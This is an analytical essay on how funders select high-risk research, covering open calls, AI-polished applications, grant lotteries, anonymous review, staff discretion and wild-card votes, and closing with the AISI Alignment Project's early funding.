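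The call seems to have attracted novel ideas. The evaluators used a model trained on papers behind Nobel Prizes to compare the applications with funded projects on similar subjects from three other UKRI schemes. Compared with those projects, the pilot's first-round applications had 1.55 times the odds of counting as highly novel, and its second-round applications had 2.32 times the odds.

That is encouraging, especially as most of the pilot's applications were turned down, while all the comparison projects had won funding. However, 93% of the comparison projects came from one programme on global challenges. The pilot's applicants also knew that UKRI wanted new approaches and may have worded their summaries to match. Because the comparison covers all the pilot's applications, it is evidence of what the call attracted rather than what the panels chose.

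The pilot also shows that an open call can prompt new ideas, which is what sandpits are designed to do. Some applicants developed ideas and partnerships specifically for the call, and one said that even failed bids had created links that might lead to later work. Others brought ideas they had held for years, including some that other funders had rejected.

When the evaluators asked 782 applicants what they would have done without the scheme, 70% said they would have reworked the application for another scheme or funder, and 23% said they would have waited for a suitable opportunity. Many of these ideas therefore had some chance elsewhere, although applicants feared that rewriting them for a single discipline would weaken them. Several research councils thought their usual schemes would not have funded quite a few of the winners. UKRI evaluated the scheme with its contractors, so it was partly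 judging its own work.

The process was slow. UKRI took 13 months from launch to awards in the first round and 16 in the second, whereas its metascience sandpit was due to take just over seven from opening applications to starting projects. Many applicants also thought two years of funding was too short for new collaborations to produce much. UKRI will not continue the scheme in its current form, but says it will use the lessons elsewhere.

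Open calls can also support much larger high-risk projects. Austria's science fund, the FWF, chose five of 45 applications to its Emerging Fields programme and gave them €31 million, an average of about €6.2 million each. The success rate was 11%, three times that of the UKRI pilot's first round. Strangers at a sandpit could hardly plan a project of that size in two days, so a funder spending this much on each idea has good reason to prefer written proposals from established teams.

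### Applications written with AI

All of these designs rely heavily on written applications, and AI has made competent writing very easy to produce. In July 2025 NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after finding that some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI.

Each extra application adds to the cost of review. Boudreau and colleagues quote an estimate that reviewing each NIH proposal takes $1,700 worth of a faculty member's time. At that rate, reviewing a thousand extra applications would cost $1.7 million, even if none deserved funding.

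AI also makes a polished application less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of applicants have a strong project, and that 80% of those applicants write a polished proposal, compared with 30% of the rest. A polished proposal then has a 40% chance of describing a strong project. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 70%, the chance drops to about 25%. It will fall whenever AI increases the share of polished proposals proportionally more among weak applicants than among strong ones.

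The same problem affects how applicants describe themselves. Funders have begun to ask for narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of listing publications. One of the pilot's assessors told Davé and colleagues that AI can now tailor such a CV to any opportunity with little input from the applicant. This matters for unconventional researchers because a narrative CV is supposed to let them explain achievements that a publication list would miss.

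Limiting the number of applications gives panels less to read, but doesn't make the remaining applications more informative. A ban on AI-written text is hard to enforce and could penalise researchers who use AI to write in a second language. It is also misdirected, because using software to draft a proposal doesn't make the idea worse.

The funder should rely less on prose. It could ask for something that is harder to produce without understanding the idea, such as a worked example, a preliminary calculation or the result that would make the applicant give up. AI can help with those too, so the funder should also talk to shortlisted applicants. Written replies like those in the UKRI pilot are no longer much of a test, but applicants can't easily delegate a live conversation to AI. Twenty-minute calls with 30 applicants would take each interviewer ten hours.

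## Drawing lots among proposals that pass review

A panel that funds the proposal ranked 20th and rejects the one ranked 21st is mostly guessing when about half the variation in three reviewers' average scores comes from who the reviewers were. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed acknowledging this by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers approve. The two microbiologists expected a lottery to reduce bias and produce a more varied group of winners.

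Drawing lots may also let a funder of high-risk research support unusual ideas that would place low in a final ranking, but the evidence for this is weak.

### Where to put the draw

The narrowest kind of lottery only breaks ties at the funding line, after the panel has ranked proposals as usual. According to *Funding by lottery*, an encyclopedia article, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the UK's Natural Environment Research Council do this in at least some of their calls. If the panel funds the clear favourites before the draw, the scheme is a lottery "with bypass". The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, uses a much wider draw that includes every application above a quality threshold, about 60% of the total.

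The more proposals enter the draw, the less the outcome depends on reviewers' judgments. Suppose 100 proposals compete for ten grants, and three reviewers score each one about as consistently as the reviewers in the medical-school experiment did. Differences between proposals then explain 51% of the variation in average scores, so the correlation between average score and quality is √0.51, or 0.71. The table shows how much better the average funded proposal would be than the average submitted proposal, assuming quality is normally distributed.

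| Rule for awarding ten grants | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Fund the ten best scores | 1.25 |
| Fund the top 8, draw 2 from the next 4 | 1.24 |
| Fund the top 5, draw 5 from the next 15 | 1.16 |
| Draw 10 from the top 20 | 1.00 |
| Draw 10 from the top 60 | 0.46 |

Drawing lots only to break ties loses almost none of the benefit of review, but it also changes very little. Drawing from the top 60 loses nearly two-thirds of that benefit and leaves the best proposal with at most a one-in-six chance of funding, which is a serious drawback for a funder who wants one outstanding result. However, the calculation treats quality as whatever a large enough group of reviewers would agree on. If reviewers all underrate unusual ideas, the low-scoring proposals are better than their scores suggest, and a wide draw loses less.

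A draw at the end saves only the work of final ranking, because applicants still write full proposals and reviewers still read them. The British Academy introduced its lottery partly to reduce its assessors' workload, but applications then rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The assessors save time overall only if checking a proposal against the threshold takes less than about 55% of the time they used to spend judging it.

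Drawing lots before review saves much more working time. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studied a German foundation that does this for projects in higher education. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters and chose 500 people by lot to write full proposals. Of these, 461 did so and 152 won funding. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so.

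But the draw eliminated more than nine in ten of the eligible ideas before anyone had judged them. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending 10.7 hours on each expression of interest, or about 65,000 hours in total. Three readers could have spent ten minutes each on every submission in about 3,000 hours. A funder looking for a rare excellent idea should pay readers to assess every eligible submission.

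### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants in 2022 and has since extended the trial to 2028. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Most of the increase in their share of awards came from the increase in their share of applications, since awards would have risen to 16% if the two shares had stayed in the same proportion.

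A fair draw can make a group's share of the awards differ from its share of the pool only by chance. The remaining gap of two percentage points therefore probably arises at the quality threshold, where Fellows of the Academy still decide which proposals pass.

The lottery seems to have attracted applicants. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the small grants scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes before and after 2022, and estimates that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group analysed, but disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison removes trends that affected all the Academy's applicants, but not other changes specific to the small grants. Emond, one of the three authors, works for the Academy.

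Women's share of awards at the German foundation rose from 38% to about 47% after it introduced its draw. Luebber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, and the increase would not be significant at the usual 5% level in ordinary two-tailed tests. Before the draw, the foundation also considered applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours people who can set aside other commitments to write one quickly.

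A wider range of applicants may bring a wider range of ideas, but these studies counted people and did not measure how novel the proposals were.

### What the New Zealand and Volkswagen lotteries can show

Lotteries make good experiments because winners and losers differ only by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43).

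These results are inconclusive because winning might have reduced a researcher's publications by a third or raised them by 39%. In *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) wrote that they strongly suspected going without funding would hurt productivity, and that they looked forward to the evidence from New Zealand. Testing this will take a larger trial, since the New Zealand draw decided only three to eleven grants a year, according to the Volkswagen Foundation.

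Every applicant in the New Zealand trial had passed the same review and entered the same draw, so the trial measures the effect of receiving the money, not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel.

The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme comes closer to testing the selection method. It offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering, and made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications between 2013 and 2021. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, from 2017 the jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then drew the same number from a drum containing all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices. The drawn projects are therefore a random sample of what the jury considered fundable, and comparing them with the jury's choices shows what its final ranking added.

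It seems to have added little. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and the evaluators, Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, found no difference in the number of articles or patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that later funding and careers were also similar. It is an account of a talk by the scheme's manager to a group that campaigns for better research assessment.

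This is the best evidence so far that a draw among fundable proposals does no great harm, but a moderate difference is still possible. If each group had 70 projects, the 95% interval for the difference between two shares of 60% would run from about −16 to +16 percentage points. A jury might also be no better than chance at picking projects that publish something, but better at picking the one project that matters.

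### Austria's 1000 Ideas

Austria's FWF combines a lottery with several other unusual features in its 1000 Ideas programme. According to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, the grants are worth €50,000 to €175,000 and last up to two years. Applicants submit seven pages without their names or CVs, and the FWF tells them that the "courage to fail" is part of the programme. The rules also limit the damage that failure can do to careers, because lead researchers must already hold at least a half-time post and the grants cannot pay for doctoral students.

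*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program selects proposals. Two members of the FWF's board score each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. In a recent call, 50 to 60 of roughly 220 proposals reached this stage. If the two board members' scores for a lower-scoring proposal differ by more than two points, the board puts it in a separate group. Jurors may read the proposals in this group, or any other low-scoring proposals, but they don't have to.

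The jury then recommends some proposals for immediate funding and labels others "worthy of funding". The board draws about the same number of winners from the second group, using sealed letters, and never tells winners whether they were recommended or drawn. From 2020 to 2025, 107 of 1,135 applications succeeded.

Technopolis evaluated the programme for the FWF and compared it with the FWF's ordinary project grants. The most striking result concerns how much outcomes varied, which the table shows as the standard deviation of researchers' citations after the funding decision, adjusted for field, individual and trends over time.

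| | 1000 Ideas | Ordinary grants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 3.009 | 2.454 | 0.555 |
| Unfunded | 2.969 | 2.521 | 0.448 |

Among funded researchers, the spread in citations is 23% greater in 1000 Ideas. Vingre and colleagues credit the programme with this, because the difference among unfunded applicants is not statistically significant. But that difference is still 18%, about four-fifths as large in absolute terms. Most of the extra spread therefore also appears among people who received no money, which suggests that the call attracts researchers whose citations vary more. According to the annex, these figures cover everything a researcher published in a year, not just the papers from the project.

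On average, the evaluation found no systematic difference in short-term citations or in disruption, which measures whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. The citation estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from a small loss to a very large gain. Compared with ordinary grants, 1000 Ideas raised citations by an estimated 0.60 (standard error 0.38, 95% interval −0.14 to 1.35), while the average in the data is 1.58. Only the first three calls, which made 66 grants, were early enough for the winners to be followed for three years.

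"Novel interdisciplinarity" rose by 0.027 more among funded researchers than among unfunded ones (standard error 0.013), about a sixth of a standard deviation. The rise was 0.023 larger than among researchers with ordinary grants, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The annex defines this measure as the diversity of fields in a paper's references, so a paper can score highly even if the combination of fields it cites is decades old. The text-based measure of novelty did not increase, so the grants may have broadened people's research without making it more novel.

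Of the 56 awardees who answered, about 21% reported a failure, such as a major hypothesis that the data did not support. This understates how often projects fail, because 45% said their projects were still running. Among the rest, 39% reported a failure. One researcher who could not answer the original question called the project "a learning success but not a publishing success". Nobody asked holders of ordinary grants the same question, and their hypotheses are sometimes wrong too. The failure rate is therefore consistent with high-risk research but doesn't show that 1000 Ideas funds riskier research than the FWF's other programmes.

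### Whether the lottery favours novelty

Vingre and colleagues also conclude that the lottery changes what the FWF funds, by making applicants' past citations matter less and the novelty of their earlier work matter more. If this were true, it would be a strong reason for a funder of high-risk research to draw lots.

A fair draw cannot favor applicants with a record of unusual papers. If 50 of 75 proposals will be drawn, each has a two-in-three chance, whatever the applicant has published before. If a trait seems to predict who wins, the cause must be chance, the way the analysts assembled the data, or an unfair draw.

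The evaluators measured traits of applicants' earlier papers, not of the proposals. They estimated how each trait was related to being funded, separately for proposals that entered the draw and for the others. The table shows the change in the chance of funding, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in each trait. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Trait of earlier papers | Outside the draw | In the draw |
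|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.2 (0.9) | −15.8 (6.6) |
| Diversity of fields cited | −2.0 (0.9) | +10.5 (5.1) |
| Disruption | −0.4 (2.0) | +52.6 (27.6) |
| Distance of text from earlier work | −2.0 (1.1) | +3.3 (8.7) |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 (14.6) | −30.9 (57.0) |

The evaluation's own numbers contradict the claim that the lottery reduced reliance on citations. Outside the draw, past citations made practically no difference, as one would expect when reviewers don't know who the applicants are, so there was no reliance for the lottery to reduce. Inside the draw, highly cited applicants did worse, which could happen in a fair lottery only by chance.

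Chance is a plausible explanation because so few people were in the draw. Vingre and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results indicative. Of the 63 awardees who rated the riskiness of their projects in the survey, 30 had won outright, so 33 had won in the draw. A total of 39 respondents had been in the draw, which leaves only six losers. Since 29% of unfunded applicants responded, six replies would correspond to roughly 20 losers across all five calls. This estimate is crude, but a comparison of some 50 winners with 20 losers can easily produce large differences by chance. It would also mean that around 70% of the proposals in the draw won, so the draw rejected relatively few.

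Still, three of the five estimates within the draw differ from zero at the 10% level. The estimates aren't independent, because they describe the same people, but if they were, chance alone would produce this result less than 1% of the time. So the data may also be skewed, and the annex describes a possible cause. The evaluators kept every application from people who never won a 1000 Ideas grant, but only the first successful application from people who did, which removed any earlier failures.

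This rule inflates the apparent success rate of any group that tends to reapply. Suppose 100 conventional and 100 unconventional researchers enter a draw with a 30% chance of winning, and only the unconventional ones re-enter after losing. The conventional group has 30 wins and 70 losses, a success rate of 30%. The unconventional group has 30 wins in the first draw and 21 in the second, and the rule removes the first losses of those 21. That leaves 51 wins and 98 losses, an apparent success rate of 34%. Combining several calls can also mislead if both the odds and the kinds of applicants changed from year to year and the analysis doesn't adjust for it.

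A draw can prevent a jury from penalising novelty in its final ranking. Suppose a jury has ten grants to award among 40 fundable proposals, eight of them unusual. A draw would fund two unusual proposals on average. That is twice as many as if the jury's ranking had put only one in the top ten, but half as many as if the jury liked unusual ideas and would have chosen four.

The Austrian jury may be closer to the second case. Among outright winners, 57% strongly agreed that their project was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those in the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The numbers are too small to show that the jury preferred risk, but there is no sign that its ranking penalised risky projects. A lottery may not be needed to protect bold ideas if the jury is clearly instructed to look for them.

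The FWF has decided to keep the programme and its anonymous review but make the draw optional, with criteria for using it set in advance. That seems sensible, since Vingre and colleagues themselves say a draw is harder to justify if the budget covers nearly all the proposals above the threshold.

### Hiding the applicants' names

1000 Ideas differs from ordinary grants in more than the draw, so comparing the two programmes can't show what the draw contributed. Only 16% of awardees agreed that the draw had influenced their decision to apply, and 23% said so of anonymity, while 89% gave the chance of seed money for a high-risk idea as a major reason. Small grants and an explicit tolerance of failure probably did more than the draw or anonymity to determine which proposals the FWF received.

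Anonymity is much more popular than the lottery. Among unfunded applicants, 85% considered anonymity acceptable for 1000 Ideas, while 57% considered the lottery acceptable. Postdoctoral researchers told the evaluators that anonymity helped them because reviewers judged the idea rather than the person. It should also help established scientists who want to move into a field where they have no track record.

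The Volkswagen scheme offers a rough test of what a draw adds to anonymous review, because its jury judged anonymous proposals both before and after the lottery began in 2017. Women received about one in six grants before the lottery and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. Anonymity alone had evidently not closed the gap, but Knoke also reports that more women applied in the last rounds, so the draw may not explain the whole increase.

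Applicants are hard to keep anonymous in a small field. One Austrian reviewer, who knew of only seven other people able to do the same work, tried to identify two applicants and got one right. Members of the international jury have agreed not to look applicants up, but the board members who do the first screening belong to the same national research community as the applicants. Vingre and colleagues recommend that trained staff or reviewers from abroad do this screening instead. Speculative alignment research is also a small field, and a reviewer may recognise an author from the idea alone.

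Anonymity also prevents reviewers from judging whether an applicant can do the work. That risk is tolerable for a €150,000 grant. A funder offering more could hide the names while reviewers judge the idea, then reveal them for a separate check on whether the team can carry it out.

### More proposals, and ideas the draw never sees

In a lottery, an adequate proposal has the same chance as an excellent one once both have passed review. This rewards researchers for submitting more proposals instead of better ones, and AI makes the extra proposals easy to write. If each entry has a 25% chance, a researcher with one entry has a 25% chance of at least one grant, and a researcher with three has a 58% chance. If everyone then submits three, each entry's chance falls to about 8%, so nobody is better off and reviewers have three times as much to read.

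The simplest remedy is to allow one application per person in each round, although teams can get around this by taking turns as the lead applicant. The FWF also bars most rejected proposals from the following call, but not those that lost in the draw, which is fair because the jury had already approved them.

There is less evidence that lotteries make applicants careless. Vingre and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey in which 75% of applicants said the draw had not changed how long they spent on their proposals. Few Austrian applicants said a draw had affected them either, but only 48% of the unfunded ones strongly agreed that they had known about it.

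A bigger limitation for high-risk research is that most rejections happen before the draw. The Volkswagen Foundation's staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each of eight rounds, so they had turned down more than four-fifths of the 5,000 before the jury saw any. Luebber and colleagues also object that late lotteries cannot undo bias at earlier stages. If 20% of applications are unusual, and screening passes 5% of those and 15% of the rest, only about 8% of the proposals entering the draw will be unusual, and a fair draw will give them about 8% of the grants.

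The funder can do more for unusual ideas by changing which proposals enter the lottery. For example, it could admit any proposal that at least one reviewer strongly supports. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of backing an unusual proposal, the proposal has a 22% chance of winning a majority but a 66% chance of winning at least one supporter. This rule would also admit more bad proposals, so it suits small grants best.

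The wording of a call can bring in ideas that nobody would otherwise submit, which changing the lottery rules doesn't do. Forty-eight percent of the 1000 Ideas awardees said their idea was entirely new and that the call had prompted it, as did 44% of unfunded applicants. Since so few said the lottery had influenced them, a funder could probably get much of this benefit even without a lottery, by offering small grants for risky ideas and saying plainly that failure is acceptable.

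## Letting programme staff decide without a panel

A funder can also skip outside review and let a staff member with a budget decide. NSF did this from 1990 to 2006 through its Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER). A researcher with an untested idea usually discussed it with an NSF programme officer, then wrote a proposal of a few pages. The officer could award up to $200,000 for up to two years. Officers could also suggest projects themselves, for example a small one based on the promising part of a proposal that a panel had rejected.

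Programme officers did most of the selection in conversation, before researchers wrote proposals. In 2005 NSF funded 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for reviewed ones, because officers had usually discouraged unsuitable ideas by then. This saves researchers a lot of wasted writing, but it favours those who know which officer to contact.

Some funders divide the decision among a few people. According to The Scientist's *Peer-review-less grants, round 1*, a visiting professor and a vice-provost drew up the shortlist for University College London's Venture Research Prize, and the provost chose the winner. NSF's INSPIRE scheme also relied on staff, but each project needed support from more than one of the agency's directorates, which cover different fields.

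### Too many successes and too little spending

SGER made 4,972 grants worth $284 million, an average of a little under $60,000 each. Wagner and Alexander report in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* that more than 10% led to transformative results. In the 1990s, for example, one grant helped researchers show that a membrane with tiny pores could detect DNA and measure its length, which became the basis of a new way to sequence it. A 2001 review found that programme officers were spending about 0.6% of NSF's budget on SGER, although they could have spent 5%.

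Wagner and Alexander read the high success rate and the unspent money as signs that programme officers were cautious. They had expected about 1% of projects to be spectacular successes, and they cite a National Academies report that put the likely share of transformative projects at about 3%. The much higher rate suggested to them that officers were choosing ideas that would probably work. The unspent money suggested that officers could have funded many more risky projects.

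On this view, NSF should have accepted a lower success rate in return for more successes. Suppose 5,000 grants produce 500 successes, a rate of 10%, and 40,000 grants would produce 1,200, a rate of 3%. The extra 35,000 grants would yield 700 successes, or one for every 50 grants. That might still be a good use of the money, but each extra success would cost five times as much as the original ones.

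The 10% figure is hard to take literally, though, because Wagner and Alexander describe these successes as creating new fields, which would mean about 500 new fields in 16 years. Their examples came from grantees' and officers' accounts, which the evaluation team checked against citations and other records. They also count work that inspired others but did not itself succeed. There was no comparison group of ordinary grants, so a high success rate could reflect caution, good judgement or generous counting.

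The grantees' later applications don't settle the question either. Among those known to have submitted an ordinary proposal based on their SGER results, 73% had won funding, 18% had been rejected, and the rest were awaiting a decision. The success rate may be high because the ideas were never very controversial. It could also be high because a small exploratory grant is supposed to turn a hunch into evidence that a panel will accept, and because researchers whose hunches failed had little reason to apply.

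The underspending is better evidence of caution, because it continued under SGER's successor, EAGER. The Good Science Project quotes a 2014 article in *Science* reporting that NSF was spending on EAGER only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, apparently because officers were uncomfortable deciding without outside reviewers. If a project fails, an officer who funded it without reviewers has nobody to share the blame.

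Workload may have mattered too. NSF made about 310 SGER grants a year. Using the full 5% would have meant about 2,600 grants of the same size, most of them preceded by a conversation. Larger grants would reduce the number needed, and in December 2025 NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the EAGER limit from $300,000 to $400,000.

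NSF also gave its officers more discretion over ordinary grants that month. A full proposal now needs only two reviews, one of which can come from staff, and officers can recommend an award without a panel discussion. But the staff memo from NSF (2025) attributes these changes to a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, not to a wish for riskier research.

### Overruling the reviewers at ARPA-E

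ARPA-E, a US agency for high-risk energy research, asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its programme directors decide against the scores. Each director designs a programme around a technical target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars. Applicants submit a short concept paper, then a full proposal if the agency encourages one. They can reply to the reviewers' comments before the director recommends which projects to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees with the director.

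Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 ARPA-E proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Of the 165 completed projects they followed, 55% would not have been funded if each programme had chosen the same number of proposals in order of average review score. If directors had ignored the scores when choosing projects, that share would have been closer to 69%.

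Directors favoured proposals with at least one strong supporter. Each extra point on a proposal's highest reviewer score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no clear difference. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors brought more uncertain ideas into the portfolio. However, disagreement among three reviewers may reflect the reviewers more than the idea. In the medical-school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones.

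Among proposals with the same average score, those that one of three reviewers called "creative" were about 13 percentage points more likely to be funded than those that no reviewer described that way. This could easily be a chance result, because only 2% of reviews used the word, and it was the only one of 15 words tested that clearly predicted funding once the score was taken into account.

Goldstein and Kearney also report that low-scoring projects performed as well as the others in the short term, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have produced a publication, with a 95% interval from about −20 to +9. The interval for patent applications runs from about −20 to +25. Projects that would not have been funded under a ranking by lowest score were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application,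 a statistically significant difference.

Even equal performance wouldn't prove that the directors had good judgement. If review scores were unrelated to publications or patents, a director who picked low-scoring proposals by tossing a coin would get the same result. A better test would follow the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, but Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what became of them. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

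Unlike a reviewer who sees only a few proposals, a director can choose projects that complement one another. ARPA-E's battery programme, for example, funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. Such variety is a clear advantage for a funder who needs one outstanding success, because projects that rely on different assumptions are less likely to fail together.

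### One reviewer's right to fund

A funder can keep its panel but give each reviewer a golden ticket, or wild card, to choose one proposal for funding even if the other reviewers would reject it.

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, uses a version of this in its Villum Experiment programme. Its *Villum Experiment selection process* describes a panel of 21 reviewers, three of whom rate each anonymous application independently. Each reviewer has one "decisive vote", and the foundation's review form requires a written comment from anyone who uses it. The foundation tries to fund every application chosen this way, but it checks the applicants' CVs and leaves the final decision to its board. In 2025 it also drew lots to decide who could submit a full application, so a decisive vote could not help an idea that had lost the draw.

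Reviewers may not often use their wild card, which lets one juror select a project against the others' votes. In the Volkswagen Foundation's autumn 2017 round, the eight-member jury chose 17 projects for direct funding, one of them through a wild card.

Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that it matters when reviewers choose which proposal to use their wild card on. If they choose before the panel meets, they may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Waiting until after the discussion can avoid this, but they may then be afraid to back a proposal that everyone else dislikes. A funder could ask reviewers to name their choice privately before the meeting and let them use the wild card on it only if the panel rejects it.

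According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), the available evidence doesn't establish whether such overrides improve results. The published study of Villum's scheme relies on interviews and surveys about grantees' views of how risky their projects are. NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed golden-ticket trials but no evaluation of outcomes. Evidence will also accumulate slowly. If a funder uses wild cards to rescue one project a year, and each project has a 5% chance of a major success, it should expect one such success in 20 years.

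The number of reviewers also needs thought. If eight reviewers each have one golden ticket and there is money for twenty projects, the tickets could decide 40% of the grants.

### Whether the chosen projects are riskier

In *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, experts rated 50 project summaries without knowing which came from INSPIRE. They scored the INSPIRE projects significantly higher for risk and originality, but similarly for how well they crossed disciplines. The last result is unsurprising because the comparison projects came from programmes that also supported work across fields.

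Some summaries may have had only one rater, but inconsistent ratings would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, so the difference is probably real. Staff judgement may not have caused it, though. NSF had asked for bold proposals that might do badly in ordinary review, and most INSPIRE grantees had not tried ordinary review because they expected to fail. To isolate the effect of staff judgement, the evaluators would have had to compare the proposals that staff funded with those they rejected.

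The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical research charity, ran a smaller comparison between standard grants and its Showcase awards, which it launched in 1996 for high-risk biomedical research. Each award was worth £125,000 over two years. One early project, described in *Wellcome showcase awards*, explored whether scientists could genetically modify insects to deliver vaccines in their saliva. In *Evaluating high risk research*, Grant and Allen (1999) asked an expert panel how risky, novel, speculative, adventurous and innovative five Showcase awards and five standard grants were. The panel did not know which projects had Showcase funding. Grant and Allen concluded that Showcase was supporting high-risk research as intended.

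Ten projects are enough to detect a very large difference. If the schemes were equally good, the five Showcase awards would take the top five places by chance only once in 252 times. But five awards may not represent a whole programme, and we can learn almost nothing about breakthroughs from so few. If each award had a 5% chance of producing one, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five did. The comparison also tested the whole scheme, including the call's appeal to researchers with unusual ideas, and not just the way Wellcome chose the winners.

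### Which problems of panels remain

When one programme officer decides, an idea that only one expert believes in can't be rejected for a low average score, and applicants don't have to satisfy three reviewers with contradictory demands. Talking with applicants also lets the officer clear up misunderstandings and test whether they understand the idea, which matters more now that AI can polish any written proposal. Wagner and Alexander found that discussions between officers and researchers were the most effective way to develop many of the successful SGER projects. Staff can therefore help create ideas as well as choose among them.

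But a programme director who decides alone still has to recognise a good unfamiliar idea. ARPA-E's directors come from the same research communities as its reviewers and may share their prejudices. If specialists are harsher on work close to their own, as they were at the medical school, letting one decide alone won't make the decision more generous. A single director may also miss a technical flaw that one of five reviewers would have caught.

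Researchers still have to decide whether an idea is worth proposing. A quarter of SGER grantees said fear of a panel's reaction to a risky, unconventional, new or controversial idea was an extremely important reason for choosing the scheme. A sympathetic programme officer can reassure researchers with this fear only if they get in touch.

### Favouritism, taste and accountability

An officer with full discretion can fund friends, which is a particular danger in a small field such as speculative alignment research, where the officer will already know many of the applicants. Discretion can also unintentionally disadvantage whole groups. NIH institute directors can fund applications ahead of others that reviewers ranked higher. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that about 119 applications from white researchers ranked between the 35th and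 59th percentiles won funding, while none from Black researchers in that range did.

Those numbers are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because Black researchers submitted only about 1.5% of all NIH applications. If their share was the same in this range and directors treated everyone equally, we would expect about two successful applications from Black researchers, with a 17% chance of none. A funder should investigate an imbalance this size, but it doesn't prove that directors discriminated.

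Funders can handle direct conflicts of interest by giving the decision to someone else. ARPA-E gives the proposal to another director, who also manages the project if it is funded. NSF bars staff from reviewing proposals in which they have a conflict. A foundation with only one suitable expert on staff would need to find an outsider to decide these cases.

Dependence on one person's taste is harder to avoid. Some ARPA-E directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout. A funder can reduce this dependence by giving several people separate budgets and letting applicants approach any of them. An unusual idea then needs only one supporter. Because a bad idea could also get funded this way, the grants should start small.

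Fixed terms also help. ARPA-E hires its programme directors for three years, which brings in new tastes and gives them less reason to build a career on safe choices. Most will therefore have left before anyone knows whether their best projects worked.

To hold programme officers accountable, NSF has a more senior official review every recommendation, adds further review for large awards, and assesses each division's portfolio annually. Too many approvals would bring back the caution that the funder wanted to avoid. For small grants, the senior official could check for conflicts of interest and improper spending without judging the science again.

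The funder should also have officers write a paragraph on why they backed each project and keep a list of the best ideas they rejected. Comparing the two groups a few years later would show whether the projects officers chose did better than the best ones they rejected, which neither the SGER evaluation nor the ARPA-E study could establish.

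## How alignment research has been solicited so far

Funders of alignment research have relied mainly on open calls and programme staff. The largest recent programmes combine the two, with staff helping promising applicants improve their proposals. At one large philanthropic funder, staff increasingly decide which projects should exist and then look for people to run them.

### The Alignment Project

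The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched an open call named the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It started with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Later partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and lasted one year by default.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

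| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage applications | More than 800 | |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

At most 7.5% of applicants won grants, about twice the success rate in the first round of UKRI's pilot for projects that did not fit within a single research council's remit. If the 60 projects received the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

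The first stage required little writing. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. Giving every application three ten-minute readings in that week would have taken 400 hours, or ten people working full-time.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a member of AISI's research staff, known as a Research Sponsor. They worked on the budget, the research plan and the "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would make AI safer. According to AISI's *How to apply*, a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals.

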